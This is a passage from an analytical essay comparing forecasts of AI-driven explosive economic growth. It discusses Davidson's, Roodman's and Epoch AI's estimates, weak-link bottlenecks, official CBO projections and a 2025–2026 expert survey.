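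Two precedents refute the rule that growth never leaves its past range, but they are much weaker evidence about what will happen by 2100. The rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent took about 6,400 years, and the rise from 0.3 to 3 percent took about 500. Going by these dates, a forecaster who predicted at any time since 5000 BCE that growth would not reach ten times its previous record within 74 years would have been right.

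Past tenfold rises in the growth rate show that growth can go far beyond its past range, but the pattern they form has already broken down. The second rise took about a thirteenth as long as the first, so on this pattern the next should take only about 40 years. Growth passed 3 percent more than a century ago, so it should have reached 30 percent in the 1940s. An exact hyperbolic curve with a B of 0.55 allows about 55 years for the same rise, which would put it around 1960.

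Davidson also cites businesses that grow by 30 percent a year and bacteria that can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions. These examples show that complex systems can grow this fast, but not that the whole world economy could. A growing firm can hire staff and buy materials from the rest of the economy, while the world economy has no outside source of either.

### The end of the population feedback

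Growth theory offers a reason for the breakdown. The hyperbolic curve depends on the feedback between population and ideas, which works only if extra output supports more people. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Workers were accumulable too while food limited the population. But from about 1880, in the demographic transition, families in the leading economies had fewer children as they became richer. Since then, extra output has mostly made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous.

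*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out a condition that shows how much this matters. Suppose an economy increases every input that output can buy by 1 percent. If 40 percent of income goes to the owners of machines, 1 percent more machines raises output by about 0.4 percent, and 1 percent more workers adds 0.6 percent. Spending 1 percent more on research eventually raises the level of technology by about 0.32 percent, according to an estimate that accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

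| What output can buy | From machines | From workers | From ideas | Total rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, ideas and more people (before the transition) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.32% | 1.32% |
| Machines and ideas only (since the transition) | 0.4% | None | 0.32% | 0.72% |
| Machines, ideas and AI workers | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.32% | 1.32% |

Growth accelerates if the total is above 1 percent, because each round of growth sets off a larger one. Below 1 percent, each round is smaller than the last, and growth dies away unless something outside the loop, such as population growth, keeps it going. The first row somewhat overstates the total for the past, because farmland was scarce and output could not buy much more of it. But machines and workers together need to contribute only 0.68 percent for the total to reach 1 percent, so fixed resources could account for up to 32 percent of income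 before the acceleration stopped. The figure for ideas comes from modern American data, however, and its value in the Bronze Age is unknown.

Two well-known models include the demographic transition in a single account of the whole historical growth record. In Chad Jones's 2001 model, births fall once people are rich enough, while in Galor and Weil's they fall once technology is advancing fast enough. In both models, growth accelerates while population responds to output and steadies when population stops responding.

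The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the argument with a later date. He wrote that the economy was on course for infinite output until about 1960, when population growth left its hyperbolic path and caused economic growth to do the same. The dates 1880 and 1960 are compatible, because birth rates fell in rich countries long before they fell in the world as a whole. Similarly, income per person in the leading economies has fallen short of the fitted curves since about 1900, and world output since about 1960.

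This double match is the best evidence for the argument, but part of it is automatic. The fall in population growth since the 1960s lowered world output growth by about one percentage point, whether or not it affected ideas.

A rival explanation is that acceleration stopped because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson checked this in several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating anyway if population had gone on responding to output. Without that response, acceleration would have stopped even if ideas had remained much easier to find. In the table, too, removing the workers' 0.6 percent is enough to bring the total below 1, and the contribution from ideas would have to nearly double to make up for it.

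These results depend on the models being right. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that some economists consider institutions, such as secure property rights, more fundamental to growth than the number of people having ideas. On that view, a larger workforce might not have kept growth accelerating, and a workforce of machines might not restart the acceleration. If the population argument is right, though, forecasters should not extend the hyperbolic curve past the transition by default.

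### AI in place of population growth

The same argument gives a reason to expect growth to accelerate again. Davidson imagines AI systems and robots that can do any job for less than a person costs. Firms could then use output to build more workers, which would restore the 0.6 percent to the feedback loop. Artificial wombs, or a worldwide preference for very large families, could in principle do the same. Davidson accepts that this means saying "this time is different" about the returns to AI research. But he also describes it as a return to normal, since more output led to more workers for most of history.

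*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the number of automated researchers can grow without more chips, because software that needs less computing power lets the same hardware run more of them. Efficiency gains therefore act as population growth for AI labour. Without them, a fixed stock of hardware runs a fixed number of researchers, which cannot sustain even exponential growth as ideas get harder to find.

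Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could pass 30 percent a year with no new ideas at all, if AI workers were cheap enough. In their model this happens when

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They took a middle estimate of the computing power of the human brain and recent chip prices, which gave about $15,000 for hardware that could do one person's work. At that cost the economy would have to invest 20 percent of its output, which is an ordinary rate for a Western country. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced.

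The result therefore depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. However, Erdil and Besiroglu expected chip costs to halve about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold error in a little over eight years.

The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion after reviewing many models. If machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough without automated production.

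### Tasks that only people can do

All of this assumes that AI can replace workers almost everywhere. The main objection is that AI will replace them in most tasks but not all, and that the remaining tasks, which economists call weak links or bottlenecks, will hold growth back. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects weak links to slow the process.

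How tightly weak links bind depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is zero, extra output from one task is useless without more of the others, as with left and right shoes. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if machines supply some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share a of spending, output is multiplied by

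(1 ÷ (1 − a))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

They set σ at 0.3 and estimate that work a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third of the economy. With those values, unlimited amounts of such work would raise output by less than a fifth.

Erdil and Besiroglu get far larger gains from a similar formula. They let people and equipment freed by automation move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by a further 1 ÷ (1 − a). They also use a σ of 0.5 in their main example. The table shows the effect of each difference separately.

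| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Ten years of 30 percent growth multiplies output by about 14. Automating a third of the economy could not raise output that much under any of these assumptions. Automating 90 percent could, but only if the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. That is more plausible over forty years than over ten, because young people would have time to train for different careers. But if the same gain took forty years, growth would be too slow to count as explosive.

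Assuming an unlimited supply of machine work is also unrealistic. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI adds only nine times the work people already do on each task, even full automation raises output at most tenfold.

Estimates of σ differ too. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 and calculate that weak links would prevent massive gains only if σ were below about a third, which is where Jones and Tonetti put it. The cited range measures how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti explain that once firms can automate whole tasks, this differs from how easily one task can stand in for another, and probably overstates it. A low σ therefore seems the safer assumption, though nobody has measured it well.

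### How fast the weak links might go

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the spread of automation in both research and production. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one, a step they call "heroic". By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

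If AI continues that pattern, growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. But if some essential tasks always need people, income stays finite and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the simulation sets at half a percent a year.

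Neither simulation is a reliable guide. If past automation happened at half the rate ChatGPT gave, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year. The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate since then.

Davidson and colleagues reach a much earlier date with different assumptions. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Weak links do not change this result if automation advances fast enough. Both teams therefore think weak links delay an explosion, but they disagree about how quickly AI will remove them. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group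 takes weak links.

Several papers propose a final bottleneck to growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies it as checking the machines' work. Even if AI carries out 99 percent of tasks, human oversight of the remaining 1 percent prevents infinite output. That is correct, but the 99 percent row of the table shows that output could grow at least sevenfold, and perhaps several hundredfold, before reaching its limit. The bottleneck therefore does not necessarily rule out a decade of 30 percent growth.

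*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) bases its argument on physical work, where machines have long struggled with movements that people find easy. It shows that people keep some jobs if at least one essential physical task is impossibly expensive to automate, but its model assumes that essential physical tasks exist. For AI research itself, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks.

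An economist who reviewed Davidson's study argued that growth could also slow by choice, because richer people would take more time off and buy more of what machines can't improve, such as a slow dinner. Davidson replied that average world income is only about a sixth of the American average. Raising it to that level would take nearly seven years of growth at 30 percent a year, without anyone having to want more than Americans already have.

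Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could block automation by law everywhere for decades. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and the government gave up in the 1840s.

The weak-link argument is a good reason not to expect the old acceleration to return as soon as AI becomes very capable, but a much weaker reason to rule out explosive growth if machines come to do nearly everything, including physical work. The demographic argument therefore doesn't settle which trend to use, because the answer depends on how completely and how fast AI replaces workers.

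### Whether one equation is simpler

Supporters of the long acceleration also appeal to simplicity. Christiano argued against Garfinkel that a model dividing history into separate eras has more adjustable parameters than a single equation, so it deserves less credence before the data are considered.

Evidence can quickly overcome the broken curve's initial handicap. Suppose a forecaster initially considers an unbroken curve 30 times as likely as one that breaks. If each new observation is twice as probable on the broken curve, five observations would cancel the unbroken curve's advantage.

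Evidence from outside the growth data also supports the break, which would be suspect if its only justification were that the curve stopped fitting. Population records show a fall in birth rates, which removes the link that makes growth accelerate in the theory. Models such as those of Jones and of Galor and Weil can also be considered simple in one respect, since one set of rules covers the periods before and after the change. Davidson warns against trusting them too far, because they are fairly complex and economists designed them to reproduce these patterns.

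The economist who reviewed Davidson's study used his daughter's growth to illustrate the danger of extending a curve without a theory. Her weight tripled in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but biology explains why her growth slowed.

A graph can also make the long curve look simpler than it is, because the apparent size of the recent break depends on the end date chosen for the graph. Scott Alexander plotted the doubling time of world output against the number of years before 2020, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. The points fall close to a straight line until about 1960 and then turn away from it. On the time axis, the 60 years from 1950 to 2010 take up as much room as the 6,000 years from 5000 BCE to 1020 CE. One reader redrew the graph with 2050 or 2100 as the end point, which squeezed the recent points together and let a straight line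 pass close to them.

### What remains of the outside view

Every choice among the trends relies on theory. Someone who extends the hyperbolic curve assumes that output still raises the number of workers or will soon do so again, and someone who extends the trend since 1900 rejects that assumption. We can't use historical data to settle which is right, because that depends on whether machines will replace workers, which is an inside-view judgment about AI. Davidson similarly writes that forecasting world output is "closely entangled with forecasting the development of advanced AI".

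This makes it hard to claim that one side has the outside view. Roodman had used the term for the long acceleration, but in his exchange with Garfinkel he warned against taking the distinction between inside and outside views too seriously. He said that the hyperbolic curve and Hanson's series of growth modes are both arguably outside views, and that a forecast based on how bacteria multiply might be one too.

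In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the broader complaint that people had come to use "outside view" for many different methods, including extending trends, drawing analogies, deferring to experts and distrusting strange conclusions. Much of the evidence that outside views improve forecasts comes from the narrower practice of counting how often something happened in similar cases. Kokotajlo suggested dropping the term and naming the method instead.

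His complaint applies to growth forecasts. Kahneman's colleague was counting similar cases when he recalled how long other curriculum teams had taken. Extending a curve through world output is a different method, and calling it an outside view implies a reliability it hasn't shown, because its record of predicting changes in the growth rate is short and poor.

The past still gives forecasters a reason for humility about every theory of growth. As Davidson argues, someone who doesn't know why growth rose before can't rule out another rise, and ruling it out means rejecting every theory that makes it plausible. The same humility is also a reason not to be confident that a growth explosion is coming.

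Forecasters can also use the historical record to test inside views about AI. US growth stayed near 2 percent while machines went, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate, from doing a third of business tasks to doing four-fifths. Anyone who argues that automation speeds up growth has to explain why. One explanation is weak links, meaning that the tasks machines can't yet do limit total output. If that is right, growth would accelerate only as machines took over the last fifth.

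## How forecasters have picked or blended the trends

Few forecasters simply extend one trend. Some blend the trends, and others use past growth to choose a theory and then forecast from the theory. Blending looks like a compromise, but it doesn't avoid the choice. The hyperbolic curve makes explosive growth by 2100 nearly certain, and the two steady trends make it nearly impossible. So if a forecaster gives the curve a weight of w,

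chance of explosive growth ≈ w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w

A forecaster who gives the long acceleration a weight of 10 percent gets about a 10 percent chance of explosive growth. The choice of weight therefore determines the forecast, and forecasters have to justify the weight with something other than the growth figures.

### A small weight on the long curve

Roodman offered his curve as a challenge to the usual forecast of steady growth, not as a replacement for it. Economists who expect growth of 2 or 3 percent a year only have to allow some chance that the old acceleration will resume; they don't have to believe in an explosion in 2047. Allowing that chance raises the upper end of their forecast far more than the middle.

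Suppose an economist gave a 95 percent weight to the Christensen survey's forecast, centred on 2.06 percent a year, and a 5 percent weight to the hyperbolic curve. The median forecast would rise only to about 2.13 percent a year, but the chance of explosive growth would rise from almost nothing to about 5 percent. That chance matters more than the median to anyone deciding whether to prepare for explosive growth.

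This is a good argument against giving the curve zero weight, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 5 percent and 50 percent. The curve's poor predictions around the industrial revolution and since 1990 are reasons to keep its weight well below 100 percent.

### Davidson's three stories

Davidson named three options. His "standard story" extends the steady growth of income per person at the frontier. He defines it broadly enough to include both a marked slowdown by 2100 and a rise to about 4 percent a year. His "explosive growth story" extends the long acceleration until growth reaches 30 percent. His "ignorance story" extends neither trend and leaves open the possibility of another rise in growth.

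Based on the data alone, Davidson would give some weight to both trends and would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it. He therefore starts from the ignorance story, then uses growth theory to shift his forecast towards a slowdown if AI doesn't replace workers and towards explosive growth if it does.

He also built a model that draws future changes in the growth rate at random from past ones. The model gives a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2093. He trusts its probabilities only if the basic ideas of the explosive growth story are right, and he calculated his final probability another way.

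### How Davidson reached 30 percent

Davidson's calculation starts with the probability that a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any job a top-quality person could do remotely, will exist by 2080. He chose 2080 to leave two decades for growth to build up, though he thought this would probably take less time. He combined three sources to estimate this probability.

| Source | Chance by 2080 | Weight |
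|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's study of when the necessary computing power would become affordable | 50% | 0.70 |
| A 2017 survey of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 |
| Davidson's own study of comparable developments in the past | 15% | 0.15 |

The weighted average is 44 percent, which Davidson rounded to 45. Cotra was his colleague at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that published his study. Her best guess was about 70 percent, but he expected the necessary AI to be harder to build.

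Next he asked whether such AI would cause explosive growth. He gave about 80 percent weight to theories in which growth comes from new ideas, which predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. He raised the figure to 90 percent because some other theories predict the same, then cut it back to 80 because existing models may all fail in an economy that doesn't need human labour. He also allowed a 25 percent chance that an unforeseen bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, leaving a 60 percent chance that it would happen (0.8 × 0.75).

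Finally, he gave explosive growth a 2 percent chance if no such AI arrives, in case something else causes it, such as software copies of human brains. Altogether:

0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 28 percent

He rounded this to about 30 percent. The table shows his full forecast for growth in world income per person. The rounded figures add up to slightly more than 100 percent.

| Outcome this century | Probability |
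|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | About 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than twenty years, but no explosion | About 8% |
| Average growth of 1.5% to 5% a year | About 25% |
| Average growth below 1.5% a year | About 40% |

The most likely outcome in Davidson's forecast is a slowdown, but people who cite it only for the possibility of explosive growth tend to leave that out. In a shorter summary, Davidson put at least a 25 percent chance on the world economy growing about 1.4 percent a year by 2100, a rate at which it would double about every 50 years.

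The same summary gives the chance of an AI-driven explosion as "at least 10%", which can seem to contradict his 30 percent estimate. He got the lower figure by multiplying two lower limits, a 30 percent chance that the AI arrives and a one-in-three chance of explosive growth if it does. He was confident that the probability was above 10 percent but not that it was 30, and wrote that on another day he might have said 15 or 60. Erdil and Besiroglu report his 30 percent estimate as the chance of explosive growth if sufficiently advanced AI arrives, but his figure for that is 60 percent.

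### What the trends contribute to that figure

Davidson uses historical trends as evidence for theories of growth, and doesn't use any of the three as a base rate in his calculation. The long acceleration supports theories based on ideas, in which he puts 80 percent of his trust. The steady growth since 1900 supports the semi-endogenous model, which is his main reason for expecting a slowdown if AI doesn't replace workers.

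A reader who doubts the theories can therefore change the final probability a lot without disputing anything about AI. Lowering the 80 percent to 40 reduces it to about 15 percent. Critics of the ancient data might change it less than they expect, because they would have to weaken the case for the theory as well as the curve. Davidson also drew on other evidence for the theory, such as research showing that technology explains more of recent growth than extra machines and education do.

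The AI forecasts in Davidson's calculation date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that a later survey asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was 2047. If there is a 50 percent chance of this by 2047, the chance by 2080 should be well above 50 percent. If the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 is 80 percent and Davidson's other numbers stay the same, the probability of explosive growth is about 48 percent. That isn't his current forecast, but it shows that much of his 30 percent estimate reflected views about AI that many researchers no longer hold.

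Davidson now works at Forethought, a research organisation, where he studies how quickly AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it. The essay *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* reports his guess of a 50 percent chance of a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. This could happen without explosive growth, because software could improve rapidly while factories, power plants and houses still took years to build, so the two probabilities can't be compared directly.

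### Karnofsky and the reviewers

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, prompted Davidson's study and used long-run growth in his own essays about AI. He relied less on the historical record than Roodman did. His main case for explosive growth came from economic theory, with the long acceleration as further support.

Karnofsky also used history to answer the objection that forecasts of a huge change in growth need exceptionally strong evidence because growth has always been steady. He replied that growth hasn't always been steady, so the forecast doesn't need such strong evidence.

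In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky says he would fall back on Hanson's growth modes if the smooth curve turned out to be wrong. Hanson pointed out that even a "slow" new mode, with output doubling every two years, would last only forty years if it ran for twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode went through. Doubling every two years means growth of 41 percent a year, which would still be explosive. Karnofsky calls the extrapolation a best guess, since there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern. His fallback can justify taking an explosion seriously, but it can't be used to estimate the probability of one.

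Reviewers and commenters on Davidson's drafts started from different trends. Benjamin Jones stayed closest to the frontier trend, while Garfinkel stayed closest to a single slow jump in growth around the industrial revolution. The economist Anton Korinek suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30 percent a year while the human economy it trades with never does. In that case, a forecaster would first have to decide whether to count the virtual economy in world output.

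Davidson thought most economists would consider explosive growth much less likely than he did, and he listed finding out why as a question for further research.

The forecasts that give the most weight to the long acceleration are not independent. Roodman, Davidson, Cotra and Karnofsky all worked at Open Philanthropy. Davidson built on Roodman's model and gave Cotra's framework 70 percent of the weight in his AI forecast, and Karnofsky cited both Roodman and Davidson. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

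### Epoch AI's even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Open Philanthropy also supported the review, but Erdil and Besiroglu did their own analysis. They concluded that if AI automates nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, which they define as 33 to 66 percent. They consider anything below 20 percent unreasonably low.

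They accept the two percent trend as a fair starting point for most technologies. Cheap fusion power, for example, would be valuable, but they wouldn't expect it to cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI that can replace workers because output could then buy more labour, which puts such AI in a different reference class from electricity or computers. This is a good argument only if AI can replace nearly all workers.

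They also use the long acceleration in an unusual way, to estimate how often it runs into obstacles. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the farming era, or by 1.5 factors of ten. They count one major obstacle over that stretch, the point at which population stopped responding to output. A version of Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating probabilities from very few cases, then gives the chance that a new obstacle appears before growth rises tenfold again:

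1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 1.5) = 40 percent

The calculation shows that the long record can also count against an explosion, since the acceleration has already stopped once. However, a single obstacle is hardly enough to support a precise figure. Erdil and Besiroglu then calculated that land and energy supplies leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold, and so lowered the estimate to between 10 and 33 percent.

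They examined nine objections in all. They thought that five of them each had a 10 to 33 percent chance of preventing explosive growth and that the other four each had a 1 to 10 percent chance. Taking 20 percent for each of the five and 5 percent for each of the four, and treating them as independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is

0.8^5 × 0.95^4 = 27 percent

Erdil and Besiroglu reach even odds partly by arguing that the objections would tend to fail together. If millions of AI systems are very good at solving problems, they could find ways around shortages and also speed up automation. This argument seems plausible, but it raises their estimate by more than 20 percentage points, and nobody has measured how strongly the objections are connected.

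Two years later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) updated Epoch AI's view using GATE, a simulation that combines a standard economic model with estimates of how computing power and software improve. GATE doesn't extend any of the three historical trends. With its usual settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of them.

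The simulation had growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, so they added three constraints that slow growth: AI companies that capture little of the value they create, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who can't move to new jobs. With these constraints, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

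In the simulation, the optimal AI investment for 2025 was also $25 trillion, about fifty times OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate commitment. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. Investors may be missing an enormous opportunity, or the model may leave out something that investors understand. They conclude that explosive growth could happen in more circumstances than they had thought. They also argue against high confidence either way, such as a probability below 1 percent or above 99 percent, though very few serious forecasts are that extreme.

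### Two percent plus an AI effect

Many economists start from roughly 2 percent growth and add an estimate of AI's contribution, but these estimates vary widely. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Karger and colleagues' review of earlier work. The Wharton business school projects that AI will raise the level of GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, adding less than 0.04 points a year to growth in the long run. Researchers at the OECD expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over ten years in the countries most exposed to it.

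The higher estimates are mostly older. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists two from 2023, one by Goldman Sachs economists of 1.5 extra percentage points a year and one by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek of 2.8. The high and low estimates measure slightly different things, but adding them to a 2 percent baseline gives growth of 2.04 to 4.8 percent a year. Explosive growth would need about 28 extra points, ten times the largest estimate.

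This approach assumes that everything except AI will keep producing 2 percent growth, the frontier trend. The economist then estimates how many tasks AI can do, how many of those are worth automating and how much money that saves. The method is sensible for the next decade because it uses real information about jobs and costs. It is much less useful for 2100 because the list of tasks AI can do will change. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, for example, based their estimate of a 0.5 to 1.3 point gain on tasks that GPT-4, released in 2023, could perform. They also warn that the gains would probably be temporary unless AI automates the production of new ideas, which forecasters of explosive growth expect it to do.

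### Official projections

Government forecasters take a similar approach and add even less for AI. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares economic projections for the US Congress. In January, CBO (2026) projected that the American economy would grow by 1.8 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. It expected generative AI to raise productivity and lower immigration to slow the growth of the workforce. For later years, CBO expects AI to keep raising productivity growth as more firms adopt it, while an ageing population limits the supply of workers.

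AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts AI's effect on annual productivity growth at only 0.1 percentage points from 2026 to 2036. It puts total growth at 1.8 percent a year through 2036, while the Trump administration expects 3.0 percent.

Other institutions' forecasts are close to the CBO's. Karger and colleagues compared nine forecasts of annual American growth for 2025 to 2029. Eight, including those of the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, while the White House budget office's was 2.8 percent. For 2045 to 2049, they compared long-run projections by the CBO and the OECD, one of 1.3 percent and the other of 1.6 percent.

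These projections are for total output, and they fall over time mainly because the workforce will grow more slowly. They don't show that the forecasters considered explosive growth and rejected it. All the figures in the comparison are central estimates, and as Roodman's argument suggests, a central estimate of 1.6 percent is compatible with a 5 percent chance of explosive growth.

### A survey that asked about AI

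Unlike the Christensen survey, the survey by Karger and colleagues covered AI in detail. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The experts were paid.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but very few took part. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this did not change the economists' main forecasts, but it lowered their growth forecast for 2045 to 2049 under rapid AI progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

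For the growth question, respondents forecast the annualised percentage change in real US GDP from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and again from 2045 to 2050. The five-year periods avoid the problem with Christensen's 90-year average, which could hide a short growth explosion. Respondents first gave a forecast that took everything into account, then one for each of three scenarios for AI in 2030.

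In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or less, and costs no more than the people it replaces. Robots can work in any home and do the full range of skilled factory jobs. Respondents were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it.

| Group | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid progress |
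|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

All the figures are medians. The economists' 2.5 percent is well above the official projections for the 2040s, though it looks like a continuation of the recent trend. An economy growing by 2.5 percent a year doubles in 28 years, compared with 47 years at 1.5 percent. The economists therefore expect AI to offset much of the slowdown that an ageing population would otherwise cause.

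Even so, the economists don't expect anything close to explosive growth. On average they gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, but their forecast is low mainly because they expect limited growth even in that scenario, with a median of 3.5 percent. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives their medians for slow and moderate progress as 2 and 2.8 percent, so the slow and rapid forecasts differ by 1.5 percentage points.

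These economists disagree sharply with Davidson, who gave explosive growth a 60 percent chance if AI could do any remote job. The rapid scenario describes AI at least that capable, along with robots, fifteen years before the forecast period, yet the economists' median 90th-percentile forecast is 7 percent growth.

Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI and growth mainly because they expect different progress in AI. Karger and colleagues separated this source of disagreement from differing views about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and found that the second accounted for most of the disagreement. Better evidence about AI capabilities would therefore not settle the argument.

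The economists' written reasons show that they were, in effect, relying on the frontier trend. They cited historical growth rates and the decades it took electricity, cars and personal computers to affect productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The survey encouraged that choice. The GDP question came with a graph of past American growth over five-year periods, and its background didn't cover the long acceleration in world output. Respondents might have answered differently if they had seen 10,000 years of growth, though they had good reason to start from American GDP, since the question was about American GDP over 25 years. Nobody has shown how much the graph affects the answers, but a survey could test this by showing different graphs to different people.

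The survey was also poorly suited to measuring small chances of explosive growth. The organisers asked experts to double-check any growth forecast above 30 percent in case it was a typing error, though experts could leave it unchanged. When the organisers pooled the answers into a single distribution, they capped growth at 10 percent a year, although some AI experts had forecast growth well above that. The cap doesn't affect the medians, so they are still informative, but the published distributions can't show how much probability anyone gave to 30 percent growth.

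Other recent polls are less specific. In 2025, the Clark Center asked its panel of leading American economists whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next ten years. According to Karger and colleagues, most of the panelists agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

### The forecasts compared

The numbers in the next table refer to different events. Davidson requires more than ten years of 30 percent growth in income per person, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu count a single year in which world output is 30 percent above its previous peak. The CBO forecasts American GDP only to 2036. The survey respondents forecast it only to 2050, so an economist could agree with their medians and still expect explosive growth in the 2080s.

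| Forecaster | Past trend used | Main reason | Event forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Long acceleration | Growth has risen with the size of the economy | Fitted curve for world output reaches infinity | 50% by 2047, if the curve still holds |
| Davidson | Long acceleration and steady growth, both through theory | AI could restore the feedback between output and ideas | World income per person grows more than 30% a year for over ten years, starting by 2100 | About 30%, or about 60% given sufficient AI |
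| Karnofsky | Long acceleration, or growth modes if that fails | Growth rates have changed greatly before | Explosive growth this century | A "good chance", with no number |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Long acceleration, through theory | AI would let output buy more workers | World output 30% above its previous peak within a year, by 2100, given near-complete automation | About even |
| Potlogea and Ho | None; a simulation | Growth rises sharply even with several brakes | World growth above 30% a year by 2100 | Against extreme confidence, such as below 1% or above 99% |
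| CBO | Projected productivity and workforce | Slow workforce growth offsets gains from AI | Average US GDP growth to 2036 | 1.8% a year |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Recent US growth and earlier technologies | New technologies take decades to spread | US GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% a year, or 3.5% with rapid AI progress |
| AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Shown the same US growth data | Larger expected effects from AI | US GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 3.0% a year, or 5.3% with rapid AI progress |
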